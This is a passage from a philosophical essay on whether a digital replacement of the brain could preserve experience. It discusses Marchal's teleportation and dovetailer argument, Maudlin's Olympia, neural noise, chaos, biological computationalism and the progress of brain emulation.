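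Marchal allows that you might need a copy of the Milky Way to survive, so that his conclusion holds however much the doctor has to copy, but he does not claim that you do. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) explains that he is taking the idea that people are digital machines as a hypothesis, not defending it. He places no restriction on the substitution level and draws out the consequences of the hypothesis. A reader who finds them unbelievable can treat the argument as a refutation of the hypothesis.

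The hypothesis is general enough that it could be true even if the brain is a quantum computer, because an ordinary digital computer could emulate one given enough time. Marchal doubts that the brain is a quantum computer.

### Teleportation, delay and duplication

The argument has eight steps, and the first restates the hypothesis. A machine in Brussels scans you at or below your substitution level and destroys your body. It sends the description by radio to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds you from local organic material. If the description contains everything that matters, you survive the trip.

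Marchal's hypothesis includes the claim that the person survives the replacement. This is a claim about personal identity, and it goes beyond the claim that a digital brain would have experience. A functionalist who makes no claim about survival therefore need not accept the hypothesis.

In the second step, the machine in Helsinki waits a year before rebuilding you. Marchal compares two diaries, one that you carry through the scanner and one that an outside observer keeps. Only the observer records the wait, because you cannot detect it. Your description did not change during the year, and the booth you wake up in has no windows.

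Next, machines in Washington and Moscow both rebuild you from the same description. The observer can predict everything that will happen, including that one person with your memories will step out in each city. But neither diary will record being in both cities, so before you leave you cannot predict which city you will see. This *first-person uncertainty* arises even though the procedure is not random. Marchal thinks it reasonable to give each city a probability of ½, although a looser measure of credibility would also do at this stage.

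The fourth step adds a delay in one of the cities. Marchal argues that the delay cannot change the odds, since you could not detect it. In the fifth step, the scanner leaves you unharmed in Brussels while a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. Marchal treats this as another duplication, with Brussels as one of the destinations and no delay there. He concludes that your probability of finding yourself in Amsterdam is still ½, even though the scanner seems only to have taken your picture. He admits that this is counterintuitive.

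Müller doubts that the physical facts can settle such odds. You can use physics to work out how many copies there will be, but not what you should expect to experience. Giving every copy an equal chance is an additional principle, and he thinks other plausible principles would lead to very different conclusions. One could also deny that there is anything to be uncertain about. In Müller's story, a dying patient asks whether he will really wake up in a computer simulation. His doctor replies that this is not a real question, because the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later. Müller rejects the doctor's view, partly because people facing the procedure would need guidance. But someone can accept the doctor's view and still think that a digital brain would have experience, so the third step needs a separate defence.

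### Virtual surroundings and the program that runs every program

In the sixth step of Marchal's argument, a computer rebuilds you inside a virtual Washington or a virtual Moscow. The argument assumes that a computer can emulate you and the signals that reach you, and an approximate city works for a limited time. That is enough because the odds concern what you will experience next, and they stay the same even if the simulation later breaks down.

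This step is safe only if the boundary of your generalised brain is in the right place. If part of the city helps to constitute your experience, as some theories hold, rather than only sending you signals, then it belongs to your generalised brain, and the computer must emulate it at the substitution level, not just roughly.

Marchal next introduces a program called the *universal dovetailer*, which runs every possible program on every possible input. It cannot finish one program before starting the next, because some programs never finish, and no general procedure can pick out the ones that do. To see why, suppose that someone had a complete list, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on, of the programs that give an answer for every whole number. Define a new program *g* by

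*g*(*n*) = *P*ₙ(*n*) + 1

This program would also always give an answer, so it would appear somewhere on the list, say as *P*ₖ. Then *P*ₖ(*k*) would equal *P*ₖ(*k*) + 1, which is impossible. The dovetailer avoids getting stuck by alternating between programs. It runs one step of the first program, then one step of the second, then another step of the first. It keeps returning to old programs as it adds new ones, so it eventually runs every step of every program.

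Suppose a computer in the physical universe runs the dovetailer forever. If your generalised brain has a digital description, the dovetailer will produce your present state infinitely often, because infinitely many programs share your history up to now and differ afterwards. Some continue your life in surroundings like those you remember, others in very different ones. By the earlier steps of the argument, you cannot tell virtual surroundings from real ones or notice how long the dovetailer takes to return to you. So what you should expect next depends on all of these continuations.

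Marchal gives the example of dropping a pen. You expect it to fall, and would normally explain this in terms of the pen and the Earth. But if the dovetailer is running, a prediction about what you will see must account for every computation that passes through your present state. The laws of physics would have to follow from the statistics of those computations.

The size of the generalised brain no longer matters at this point, because the dovetailer runs programs that emulate a whole galaxy to any number of decimal places. Even if the doctor must copy the entire Milky Way, the dovetailer produces copies of it.

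The step depends on a universe with enough time and resources, which Marchal calls *robust*. Standish suggests that running the programs for every experience a human could have in a lifetime would be enough, though even this would take an immense universe. The step also makes the problem of odds much harder. Müller asks what you should expect if there were infinitely many copies of you, made at different times and each slightly more different from the original than the last. He thinks nobody knows. The dovetailer would create this kind of situation. Marchal argues that a suitable measure must exist if his hypothesis is true, but his argument does not supply one.

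### Maudlin's nearly motionless machine

A critic can avoid the conclusion of the seventh step by supposing that the universe is too small to run much of the dovetailer. Your future would then depend on your one physical brain, and ordinary physics would be unaffected. In his eighth step, Marchal tries to answer this objection with an argument that he published in 1988 and that the philosopher Tim Maudlin reached independently a year later.

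The argument depends on what a machine would have done with different data. In Standish's example, one program applies "and" to two stored values, and another applies "or". If both values are true, the programs pass through the same states and produce the same result, but they are still different programs because their results would have differed if only one value had been true. Campero and colleagues describe a device that counts as performing either "and" or "or" depending on how the next part of the system uses its output, so its computational description can change while the activity inside it stays the same.

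Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that this causes trouble for three claims taken together:

1. For any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program such that any machine running the right stretch of it on the right data has that experience.
2. A system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. The experience a system has at a time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

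Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty to represent the two binary digits. He then rearranges the troughs so that Klara would use them in order from left to right during the toothache. He replaces Klara with a mechanical arm that travels along the row, filling and emptying the troughs as Klara would have. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. It processes no information, so by claim 2 it has no toothache.

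Maudlin now attaches a float to each trough and connects each float by a chain to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood jams each copy at the stage of the program that corresponds to its trough. If the water in a trough were at the wrong level, the float would move, pull out the block and set that copy running in place of the arm. The machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, would now respond correctly to any data. It is therefore running the toothache program, and by claim 1 it has a toothache. But during the run in question every trough has the expected level, so the floats and the copies of Klara stay still and the only activity is that of the arm.

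Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the copy started. Olympia can no longer respond correctly to different data, so she is no longer running the program. Claims 1 and 2 therefore imply that her toothache depends on pieces of metal that have no effect on anything, which claim 3 rules out.

Maudlin gives up claim 1 and concludes that running a program is not enough for experience. But he says that a silicon brain, or even a hydraulic one, might be conscious if its parts acted on one another in the same pattern as neurons. Chalmers's chips would meet that condition, so Maudlin's conclusion does not count against every digital replacement.

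In Marchal's own version, as Standish describes it, an artificial brain consists of nodes in a glass plate that signal to one another with light, and a camera films them. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so the nodes light up as before. The plate now contributes nothing, so it could be removed, leaving only a film of a brain.

Marchal keeps claim 1 and gives up claim 3. In his view, an experience belongs to a type of computation, not to a particular machine's activity at a particular place and time. He also assumes *arithmetical realism*, the view that statements such as "1 + 1 = 2" are true independently of people and of the physical universe. Facts about which states a program passes through are arithmetical facts, so they hold even if no machine runs the program. Marchal concludes that your future depends on the dovetailer's computations whether or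 not any physical computer carries them out. Many people accept arithmetical realism, but it supports this conclusion only if a computation can produce experience without any physical activity, and that depends on resolving Maudlin's conflict as Marchal does.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, respond to Maudlin's argument by holding that a part of a machine contributes to its present experience only if that part helps to produce its present state. A memory register that the machine reads and rewrites at every step would count, but Olympia's jammed copies would not, so adding them does not give the arm a toothache. Kanai and Ma thus give up claim 1 as Maudlin states it, but still hold that experience depends on computational organisation as well as matter. Maudlin himself leaves open a similar position, on which the system's activity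 has to support the program directly.

This seems the most promising reply for someone who wants a digital replacement without Marchal's conclusion, but a smaller version of the puzzle remains. Someone could hang a piece of metal beside a *working* part, where it would jam the part only if the part made a movement it never makes on this run. The metal would change how the part would have responded, again without touching it. Kanai and Ma would have to explain whether that could affect experience.

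Standish discusses two further replies. The philosopher Colin Klein argues that Olympia is a special kind of machine that looks up answers another computation has already produced, and that nobody should expect such a computation to be conscious. The other reply appeals to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality. The spare copies of Klara would then run in other branches, so they would not be idle. But Standish points out that such a multiverse would contain every possible human experience. It would count as robust, so the seventh step would apply to it without Olympia.

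He also considers whether a computation is conscious only if it receives input from non-computational surroundings. Maudlin's machine runs on fixed data, so it would feel nothing. Dreaming brains would meet the condition because they process random noise from their own synapses. On this proposal, a digital replacement for a brain could have experience only if it received input from the non-digital world around it.

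### Why a digital mind should find a non-digital world

Details below your substitution level can vary without making any difference to you. Many computations that pass through your present state therefore differ in those details, and no single one of them is *your* computation. In the online exchange *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?* (2009), Marchal calls the resulting physics "an infinite sum of infinite histories", which no single computation can describe.

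Part of the difference comes from randomness. From the outside, the dovetailer follows fixed rules, but first-person uncertainty makes each person's future unpredictable. Standish therefore concludes that the surroundings such a person observes are non-computational. Another part comes from continuity. The discussion post *Machines was:Kim 2.1* adds that the dovetailer generates the real numbers, including those whose digits follow no rule. It can do this by working through every finite string of digits, which includes the opening digits of every endless decimal. It never completes an endless decimal, but the person inside cannot notice the wait for the next digit.

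The conclusion also applies to the replacement's hardware. Marchal (2019) says in *subjective experience* that brains and computers both support computation but are not machines. The computer in your skull would carry out digital steps, but its matter would be as non-digital as everything else you could observe.

If Marchal is right, the thought experiment's mixture of a digital mind and a non-digital world is no reason to refuse the operation, because his hypothesis predicts that a digital mind would be surrounded by a continuous and partly random world. He also expects that world to be quantum-mechanical. He compares first-person uncertainty to the uncertainty of an observer in many-worlds quantum mechanics, and he derives from the logic of self-referring machines some rules that resemble the logic of quantum measurements. But in 2004 he still listed as an open problem whether his rules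 lead to violations of Bell's inequalities, the limits on correlations that entangled particles can exceed. So he had argued for a non-digital world but had not derived entanglement.

Marchal uses the same conclusion against *digital physics*, the view that the natural world is fundamental and that a digital machine could describe it completely:

1. If the "yes doctor" hypothesis is true, digital physics is false.
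2. If digital physics is true, the "yes doctor" hypothesis is true.
3. So if digital physics is true, it is false.
4. Digital physics is therefore false.

The argument is valid, but premise 1 summarises the eight steps, so it is only as strong as they are. Marchal calls premise 2 obvious, presumably because a machine that could describe the whole world could also describe you. But the premise needs functionalism, or something like it, as well as a computable world. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, could accept digital physics and still refuse the doctor's offer.

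In Marchal's most generous version, the generalised brain could be the entire universe, if a computer could emulate the universe perfectly. This is also in tension with his argument, because such a universe looks very much like the digital universe that he claims to have ruled out. His argument works better if the generalised brain is smaller than the universe, since the computations can then differ in details outside it.

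Müller's theory provides a useful comparison, because he too starts from the question of what a person should expect to experience next and treats the external world as something that emerges from the answer. In the simplest version of his theory, a person's state is a string of binary digits, and the chance of each possible next digit depends on how readily a universal computer would produce it after the digits so far. Müller proves that for any computable rule μ for assigning probabilities, there is a chance of at least

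2^(−*K*(μ))

that the person's future will come to match that rule. Here *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Each extra digit in the program halves this minimum chance, so simple worlds have the advantage. The person should expect to find a world with simple laws whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

This sounds like the opposite of Marchal's conclusion, partly because "computable" can cover different things. A program can calculate that a fair coin has a probability of ½ of landing heads, but it can't predict the next toss. A world could therefore have computable odds and unpredictable outcomes. Müller's result still shows that starting from digital states and first-person expectations need not lead to laws that no program could describe.

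### Whether the argument is circular

Some critics argue that Marchal's reasoning is circular. His "yes doctor" hypothesis is about replacing a brain with a machine, so it presupposes brains, machines and a doctor to connect them. Marchal then claims to derive the physical world from computations. If he needed physical objects to state his hypothesis, the critics say, he has assumed what he set out to explain. The Church–Turing thesis, which he also assumes, does not resolve the circularity. In his version, all universal digital machines can compute the same functions, but this does not imply that any such machine exists.

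This is not convincing as an objection to the form of the argument. People can start with ordinary objects and discover that they are not fundamental. A physicist can examine a solid table and conclude that it is mostly empty space without denying that the table exists. Similarly, Marchal can start with doctors and computers and conclude that their existence depends on something else. Nobody disputes his starting point, that physical computers exist.

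The charge is stronger against the claim that he has explained where the physical world comes from. To do that, he would have to begin with arithmetic alone and derive what he first assumed, including stable brains and machines that a doctor could use. The 2004 paper derives some logical rules that physical propositions might obey, but it does not derive a brain.

### What a wider boundary costs

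Another objection is that a substitution level for the brain alone makes little sense, because a brain's states depend on constant exchange with its surroundings. The doctor would have to copy the surroundings too, or at least a representative local sample of them. Marchal can accept this without changing his argument. Most versions of the idea that people are machines assume a particular level, such as the network of neurons. His version requires only that some level exists, so it covers the case in which the doctor has to copy the room, the planet or the galaxy. *Machines was:Kim 2.1* extends the reasoning to machines that use an outside source for answers no program could compute.

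Kanai and Ma take a similar approach to the boundary, saying that if the correct theory of consciousness involves the body and the world, a successful emulation must include the relevant parts of both. The objection changes what engineers have to emulate but does not show that emulation must fail.

But this flexibility makes the hypothesis less informative. If a replacement that copied every neuron behaved wrongly, a defender could say that the right level was molecular. If a molecular copy failed too, the defender could say that the copy must include the body, and then the room. No failed operation could refute the claim that *some* level would have worked. Marchal says his hypothesis can be tested another way, by comparing the physics he derives from it with the physics scientists observe, but that test would not tell a doctor how much to copy.

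Learning that a very large boundary, such as one around the Milky Way, was enough to preserve experience would also be of no use to a patient. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could scan it, let alone build a replacement that responded in time. If the boundary had to include the whole universe, a computer inside the universe would have to emulate itself along with everything else, and the replacement would have nothing outside it to connect to. Marchal's hypothesis could therefore be true even if every operation a surgeon could perform ended the patient's experience.

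Someone considering a real operation therefore needs a narrower claim, on which a manageable boundary and a manageable level of detail are enough. Kanai and Ma describe what such a claim might look like. They do not require an exact copy. Suppose that *d*(*B*, *M*) measures how far the organisation of a machine *M* differs from that of a brain *B*, and that *D*(*B*, *M*) measures how far their experiences differ. They call experience *stable* if there is a fixed number *L* such that

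*D*(*B*, *M*) ≤ *L* × *d*(*B*, *M*)

If this holds, engineers can keep any change in experience as small as they like by making the copy accurate enough. If *L* were 2, for example, halving the error in the organisation would also halve the largest possible change in experience.

Kanai and Ma assume stability without proving it. They add that if tiny physical differences could produce large differences in experience, *d* would have to include them too. The inequality is therefore useful only to engineers who already know which features of a brain belong in *d* and whether a computer that rounds continuous quantities can keep the error in those features small.

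## What a digital computer leaves out of a continuous brain

According to Kanai and Ma, engineers can preserve experience by keeping the errors in a copy of a brain small enough. A digital computer will always make some errors because it rounds off continuous voltages and chemical concentrations. Whether those errors matter depends on how the dropped digits affect the brain's activity.

### Continuous, analogue and uncomputable

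A quantity is *continuous* if it can take any value within some range, and *discrete* if it can take only separate values. People often use *analogue* and *digital* for the same contrast, but Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues that this is a mistake. On his account, a device represents a quantity in an analogue way when some physical property of the device rises (or falls) with that quantity. The angle of a clock's second hand grows as time passes, so the clock is analogue even if the hand ticks. An hourglass is analogue whether it holds a liquid or separate grains of sand. Engineers in the mid-20th century built analogue computers with parts that jumped from one voltage to another, to model things that change abruptly.

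By this standard, a neuron that fires faster when something presses harder on the skin represents pressure in an analogue way, even though its *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses it sends, are separate events. A brain could therefore be analogue without depending on continuity.

A function is *computable* if some program would give the right output for every input, and a number is computable if some program could print its digits to any length you ask for. The number π is computable even though its digits never end. But most numbers are not computable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. You could list all possible programs, but no list could contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. If you picked one of those numbers at random, the chance of its being computable would be zero. So if a neuron's voltage really can take any value in a range,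 its exact value is almost certainly not computable.

### What continuity would have to do to defeat a computer

An uncomputable voltage doesn't prevent digital emulation if the brain depends only on its first few digits, because a program can store those. Emulation would be impossible in principle only if the brain also depended on the infinitely many digits that follow.

In theory, a machine could do this if it contained a quantity exactly equal to a certain real number *r* and could read any digit of it. The *n*th binary digit of *r* is 1 if the *n*th program in a list of all programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs for ever. No computer can work out all of these digits, for the same reason that Marchal's dovetailer has to alternate between programs. Theorists have also described neural networks that gain the same power from infinitely precise connection strengths. But someone would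 have to prepare or measure a quantity with unlimited precision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no evidence that anyone can do either. Ordinary analogue computers never needed such precision, because their users read the results only approximately.

Randomness does not help the brain outdo a computer either. If radioactive atoms decay at random, the endless record of their decays is almost certainly uncomputable, but it does not contain the answers to any problem that someone could set in advance. An engineer who thinks the brain needs randomness can connect a random source to the computer.

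The physicist David Deutsch proposed a general principle that would rule out any such limit on computers. According to the original Church–Turing thesis, a *Turing machine*, an idealised digital computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a person could work out by following fixed instructions. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) extended this idea from procedures to physical systems. He proposed that a universal computer working "by finite means" could perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system, including anything on which people can experiment. "Finite means" requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine moves, that its motion depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for the motion can be stated finitely.

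If classical physics were true, a Turing machine could not perfectly simulate every finite physical system, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and there are too few finite inputs to represent them all. Deutsch argues that under quantum theory, a universal *quantum* computer could perfectly simulate any real finite system, given the interactions physicists know of. The replacement in the thought experiment is an ordinary computer, but *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) adds that a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, though the time needed grows exponentially. The two kinds of machine can therefore eventually compute the same things, but at different speeds. Speed also matters for a brain replacement, because the patient has to respond in real time, for example to catch a ball.

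Deutsch's principle also does not guarantee an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, which is what a functionalist needs. Deutsch counts a simulation as perfect if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could statistically distinguish it from the original, and he describes the result as a black box.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make three objections to arguments that rely on the principle. They are arguing against the claim that computers could match human intelligence, but their objections also apply here. First, the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Second, it guarantees a simulation only if the equations and the starting state are already known. For a brain, that would mean knowing the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that exchange energy and information with them. Third,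 even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single history and could not predict an open environment.

The first objection is correct, and Deutsch himself treats the principle as an empirical claim. The second would be decisive if the substitution level were individual particles, because nobody will ever measure 10²⁶ of them in a living head. If the level is higher, engineers need to measure far less. The third doesn't affect a replacement in the real world, which has to respond to its environment but doesn't have to forecast it.

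### Rounding and noise

A calculation shows how little a moderately accurate computer would lose. The figures in it are illustrative. Suppose that the voltage across a neuron's membrane can vary over a range of 100 millivolts (mV), and that a computer stores it in 12 binary digits, or bits. Twelve bits can distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 values, so the gap between neighbouring values is

100 mV ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.024 mV

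The typical error from rounding to the nearest value is the gap between values divided by √12, or about 0.007 mV. If the real voltage jitters at random by about 0.5 mV, the jitter is about 70 times larger than the rounding error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so rounding would raise the total from 0.5 mV to about 0.50005 mV. Each extra bit would halve the rounding error.

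The blog SelfAwarePatterns makes the same point about recorded music. A digital recording loses some of the original sound, but an analogue system never behaves quite the same way twice, so the engineer only has to keep the rounding error below that natural variation.

Real neurons may be noisier than the example assumes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the whisker area of the cortex in living rats. One extra spike in a single neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. From this, they calculated that membrane voltages must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 mV for reasons unrelated to any stimulus, which is more than 300 times the rounding error above. They call this variation pure noise that carries no information, and infer that the cortex probably relies mainly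 on how often neurons fire and much less on the exact timing of single spikes.

Some parts of the cortex are less variable. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes per touch often varied as little as possible. Some variation is unavoidable because spikes come in whole numbers, so a neuron that averages 0.4 spikes per touch has to fire on some touches and not on others. A computer emulating these cells must get the timing right to a millisecond or so, which is easy for a chip that performs a million steps in that time.

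It is also unclear how much of the variation is noise. Single cortical neurons can respond very reliably when experimenters stimulate them directly in a dish, and *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* attributes most of the variability in living animals to activity in the surrounding network. Activity that looks random in a recording from one cell may therefore result from the state of thousands of others. If so, the engineers have to include those other cells, but they don't need greater numerical precision for each one.

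Singh and Levy (2017), in *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, used a detailed computer model of a single cell to rank its sources of noise. Variability at the synapses was the largest source, followed by the random opening of sodium channels and then heat. With this noise, the time between spikes conveyed about 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight possibilities, so twelve bits would be ample for such a signal.

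### Chaos and the exact future

Small errors grow exponentially in a *chaotic* system, and the 28 extra spikes in the rat's cortex suggest that something similar can happen in brains. Suppose, for illustration, that a computer stores every quantity to within one part in 2⁵³, which is standard for scientific work, and that errors double every 10 milliseconds. After 53 doublings, a little over half a second, the error is as large as the quantity itself. Doubling the number of bits delays this by only another half a second. The engineers would need about 360,000 bits for every quantity to keep the copy on the same course as the brain for an hour.

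No practical level of precision would therefore make the copy do exactly what the brain would have done. But the brain itself would not reliably repeat its behavior from the same starting state. At the same rate of growth, a random jitter of 0.5 mV in a range of 100 mV would grow to fill that range in under 80 milliseconds. If someone could return your brain to its state at breakfast and rerun the morning, your thoughts would soon differ from the ones you had the first time.

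It is more reasonable to ask that the copy behave as your brain *might* have behaved, with the same odds. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, compare this to modelling the climate. A tiny rounding error ruins a weather forecast within weeks, yet a computer can still reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. A chaotic system stays within a limited set of states, called its *attractor*, and a digital copy can stay within the same set while following a different path.

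Landgrebe and Smith's work suggests a difficulty with this comparison. They stress that brains are *non-ergodic*, which means the average over one long history can differ from the average over many possible histories. Their example is a gamble that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. The average wealth of many players grows by 5 per cent a round, but almost every player loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run. A person's life is somewhat like this, because an early accident can change everything that follows. A brain and its copy might differ in one trivial decision, acquire different memories and never become alike again. So a match in long-run averages is the wrong standard for a person. The copy can instead match the brain's range of possible futures from its present state and how likely each one is, just as two players of the gamble face the same odds and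 end up with different fortunes.

This also requires a small change to Chalmers's arguments, in which a functional duplicate does exactly what the original would have done. With a real digital circuit in your head, flipping the surgeon's switch could change what you say next. But if the copy is good, any change is one that ordinary noise could also have caused. You would be no more likely to exclaim that the apple had turned blue than if the surgeon had left the switch alone.

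It would be odd if experience depended on the digits that a computer rounds off from the brain's exact values. Those digits lie far below the level of the noise, so their effects on what you say are indistinguishable from chance. If experience depended on them, the colours you see could be changing all the time without your noticing, as Chalmers warned. A more defensible objection to digital replacement is that experience requires a continuous process, whatever its exact values. Tiny rounding errors don't answer this objection, because a digital computer still moves in discrete steps, however small they are.

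### Whether any level of the brain stands alone

The rounding example took for granted that the engineers knew which quantities to store. In the essay *Is the mind a program?*, Euan McLean argues that the brain may offer no manageable list. He assumes that the physics of the brain encodes every detail of a person's experience, and asks whether a classical computer on Earth, running a simplified model of your brain at normal speed, could bring about the same experience. The model would have to meet three conditions:

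1. It is simple enough for such a computer to run.
2. It is *causally closed*, meaning that its present state is enough to predict its next state, without any help from the details it leaves out.
3. It contains enough information to determine what the experience is like.

A spreadsheet program comes close to meeting the second condition. Anyone who knows the numbers and formulas can predict what it will display without tracking the electrons in the chip. For the brain, the obvious candidate is a model that tracks only which neurons are firing. McLean thinks this model is simple enough and may well capture the mind, but that it is not closed.

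His main example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Drawing on a 2022 paper by Rosa Cao, he lists several ways it affects the firing of neurons. ATP spreads waves of calcium through astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, and these waves alter neural activity. Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes people sleepy. Inside cells, it forms another molecule that can change a neuron's response in less than a second. A modeller who adds ATP must also add whatever affects its movement, such as temperature and electric fields, and the model soon becomes too complicated to run.

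McLean also argues that brains had no evolutionary reason to develop a closed level. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but a brain only has to run one mind. The separation also uses energy, and chips designed more like the brain can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Finally, natural selection adds each new feature by altering what is already there, until every part depends on every other.

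Commenters on the essay pointed out that nothing is perfectly closed, since even a laptop with a loose wire will depart from its program. McLean agrees that closure comes in degrees and claims only that the brain has less of it than people suppose. Another commenter suggested that leaving out ATP might just remove a source of error. McLean answers that each mechanism is a weak candidate by itself, but there are so many that at least one probably matters.

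This reply is not enough, because a mechanism can matter and still be easy to include in a model. The pressure in a tyre depends on its molecules, yet a mechanic can predict it from the temperature, the volume and the amount of air. If the average level of ATP in a small region gives the right odds of firing, the model needs only one more number for that region and can treat the remaining fluctuations as noise. The description would then be closed in the sense that its current state fixes the probabilities of its later states, which is the most that a noisy brain allows. McLean would be right if local fluctuations had systematic effects that averages missed, and if the same were true of many other substances. His examples suggest this could be so but do not show how large the effects are.

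McLean's conclusion is also limited to whether a simulation would have the *same* experience. A simplified model that got some of the chemistry wrong might resemble you after a bad night's sleep. He leaves open whether a simulation could have some other kind of experience.

### Computation that depends on its material

A sufficiently powerful computer would overcome McLean's objection, but not the one raised by the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru. Their 2025 paper defends *biological computationalism*, the view that the brain computes, but in a way that digital machines do not. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* quotes their summary that in a brain "the substrate is the algorithm".

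They give three reasons. The first is that the brain's computation is a *hybrid*, in which discrete events such as spikes constantly interact with continuous processes. Some neurons never spike and instead pass on signals through smoothly varying voltages, which can carry more information per second than a train of spikes. Electric fields from groups of neurons also change how readily their neighbours fire, without any synapse between them. The second is that the brain's levels are *inseparable*. What happens in an ion channel affects a whole network and the network affects the channel, so no single level contains the computation. The third is that scarce energy shapes both of these features. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is too little to run separate layers, so it uses the same processes at several levels, and its activity keeps altering its structure.

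In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic describes how he and his colleagues measured how tightly the brain's small-scale and large-scale activity depend on each other. The dependence was stronger when people were awake than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, which fits the theory. Other results fit less well. The dependence was also low in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, and mostly lower under a powerful psychedelic than in ordinary waking, so it seems to follow wakefulness better than experience.

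Milinkovic says that the three features are at best necessary for consciousness. He and Aru do not think that only living things could have them, and Chandaria and colleagues note that this view allows for a nonbiological system that computes in the same style. Milinkovic and Aru might therefore have no objection to a replacement brain with fluids and electric fields in it, but they would object to a digital one.

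SelfAwarePatterns begins its functionalist reply by arguing that an algorithm and its material are not separate in a computer. Loading a program rearranges the physical switches in the computer's memory, and the new arrangement makes the machine behave differently. So in a running computer, as in a brain, the algorithm is the substrate. The hardware and software layers exist to help engineers understand and maintain the machine. The difference between a computer and a brain is how quickly someone can rearrange it.

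This is a good answer to the slogan, though perhaps not to the whole theory. The voltages in a digital chip vary continuously, but designers make sure the variation doesn't affect the result. Milinkovic and Aru argue that in the brain, continuous variation is part of the computation. A functionalist can accept that and still ask what would go wrong if a computer calculated the continuous part with an error smaller than the brain's own noise.

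Klatzmann and Doerig pose a dilemma for the theory that consciousness requires living tissue. If living tissue processes information in a way that no digital machine could match, the theory is testable, but its supporters have to show both that this ability is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the integration of signals in the branches of a neuron, but nobody has shown that a machine could not integrate them too. If a machine could process information exactly as living tissue does, a patient with a chip in the brain would report no change, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, and no experiment could support the claim that any experience had been lost.

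The first half of the dilemma is a serious problem for Milinkovic and Aru. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that they connect their three features with the unity and continuity of experience, but do not show that the features make up consciousness rather than just accompany it in animals. The second half is weaker. Klatzmann and Doerig admit that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it, and, as in Dennett's story, the patient's reports could not prove that the chip had *preserved* experience either.

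### Electronic parts in living tissue

Neuroscientists have already put electronic parts into working neural circuits. In 2000 Attila Szücs, Allen Selverston and colleagues reported building an electronic neuron and connecting it in both directions to cells from the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. When the living cells had lost their normal rhythm, adding the electronic neuron restored it. Their device was analogue, so it supports the idea that electronics can replace a neuron, but doesn't show that the electronics can be digital. A technique called the *dynamic clamp* is better evidence that they can be. Thousands of times a second, a digital computer measures a living cell's voltage, calculates the current that a missing ion channel or synapse would supply, and injects it. Researchers have used the technique on crab neurons since the early 1990s.

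In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. For each patient, they fitted a computer model that used activity in one part of the hippocampus to predict activity in another. When they stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern, the patients' memory for images improved by about a third. However, the model only assisted existing tissue and did not take over its function.

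Klatzmann and Doerig describe a case that bears more directly on experience. Researchers placed electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and produced simple visual sensations, which the patient reported. These reports are stronger evidence of experience than a fully digital patient's would be, because the patient's brain was almost entirely alive. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about digital experience. The electrodes supplied an input, and living cortex may have done everything the sensation required. A stronger test would replace the cortex that responds to the electrodes, but nobody has done that.

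### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Replacing a whole brain is much further off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and uses the same distinction between simulation and emulation. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the person's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

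An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a model that combines the two. The table shows how far researchers had got with each by late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Activity recorded at once | Wiring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 50% of neurons | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
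| Zebrafish larva | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | Complete adult brain maps | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 1 million neurons, some 1% of the brain | 1 mm³ of cortex with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed pieces of cortex |
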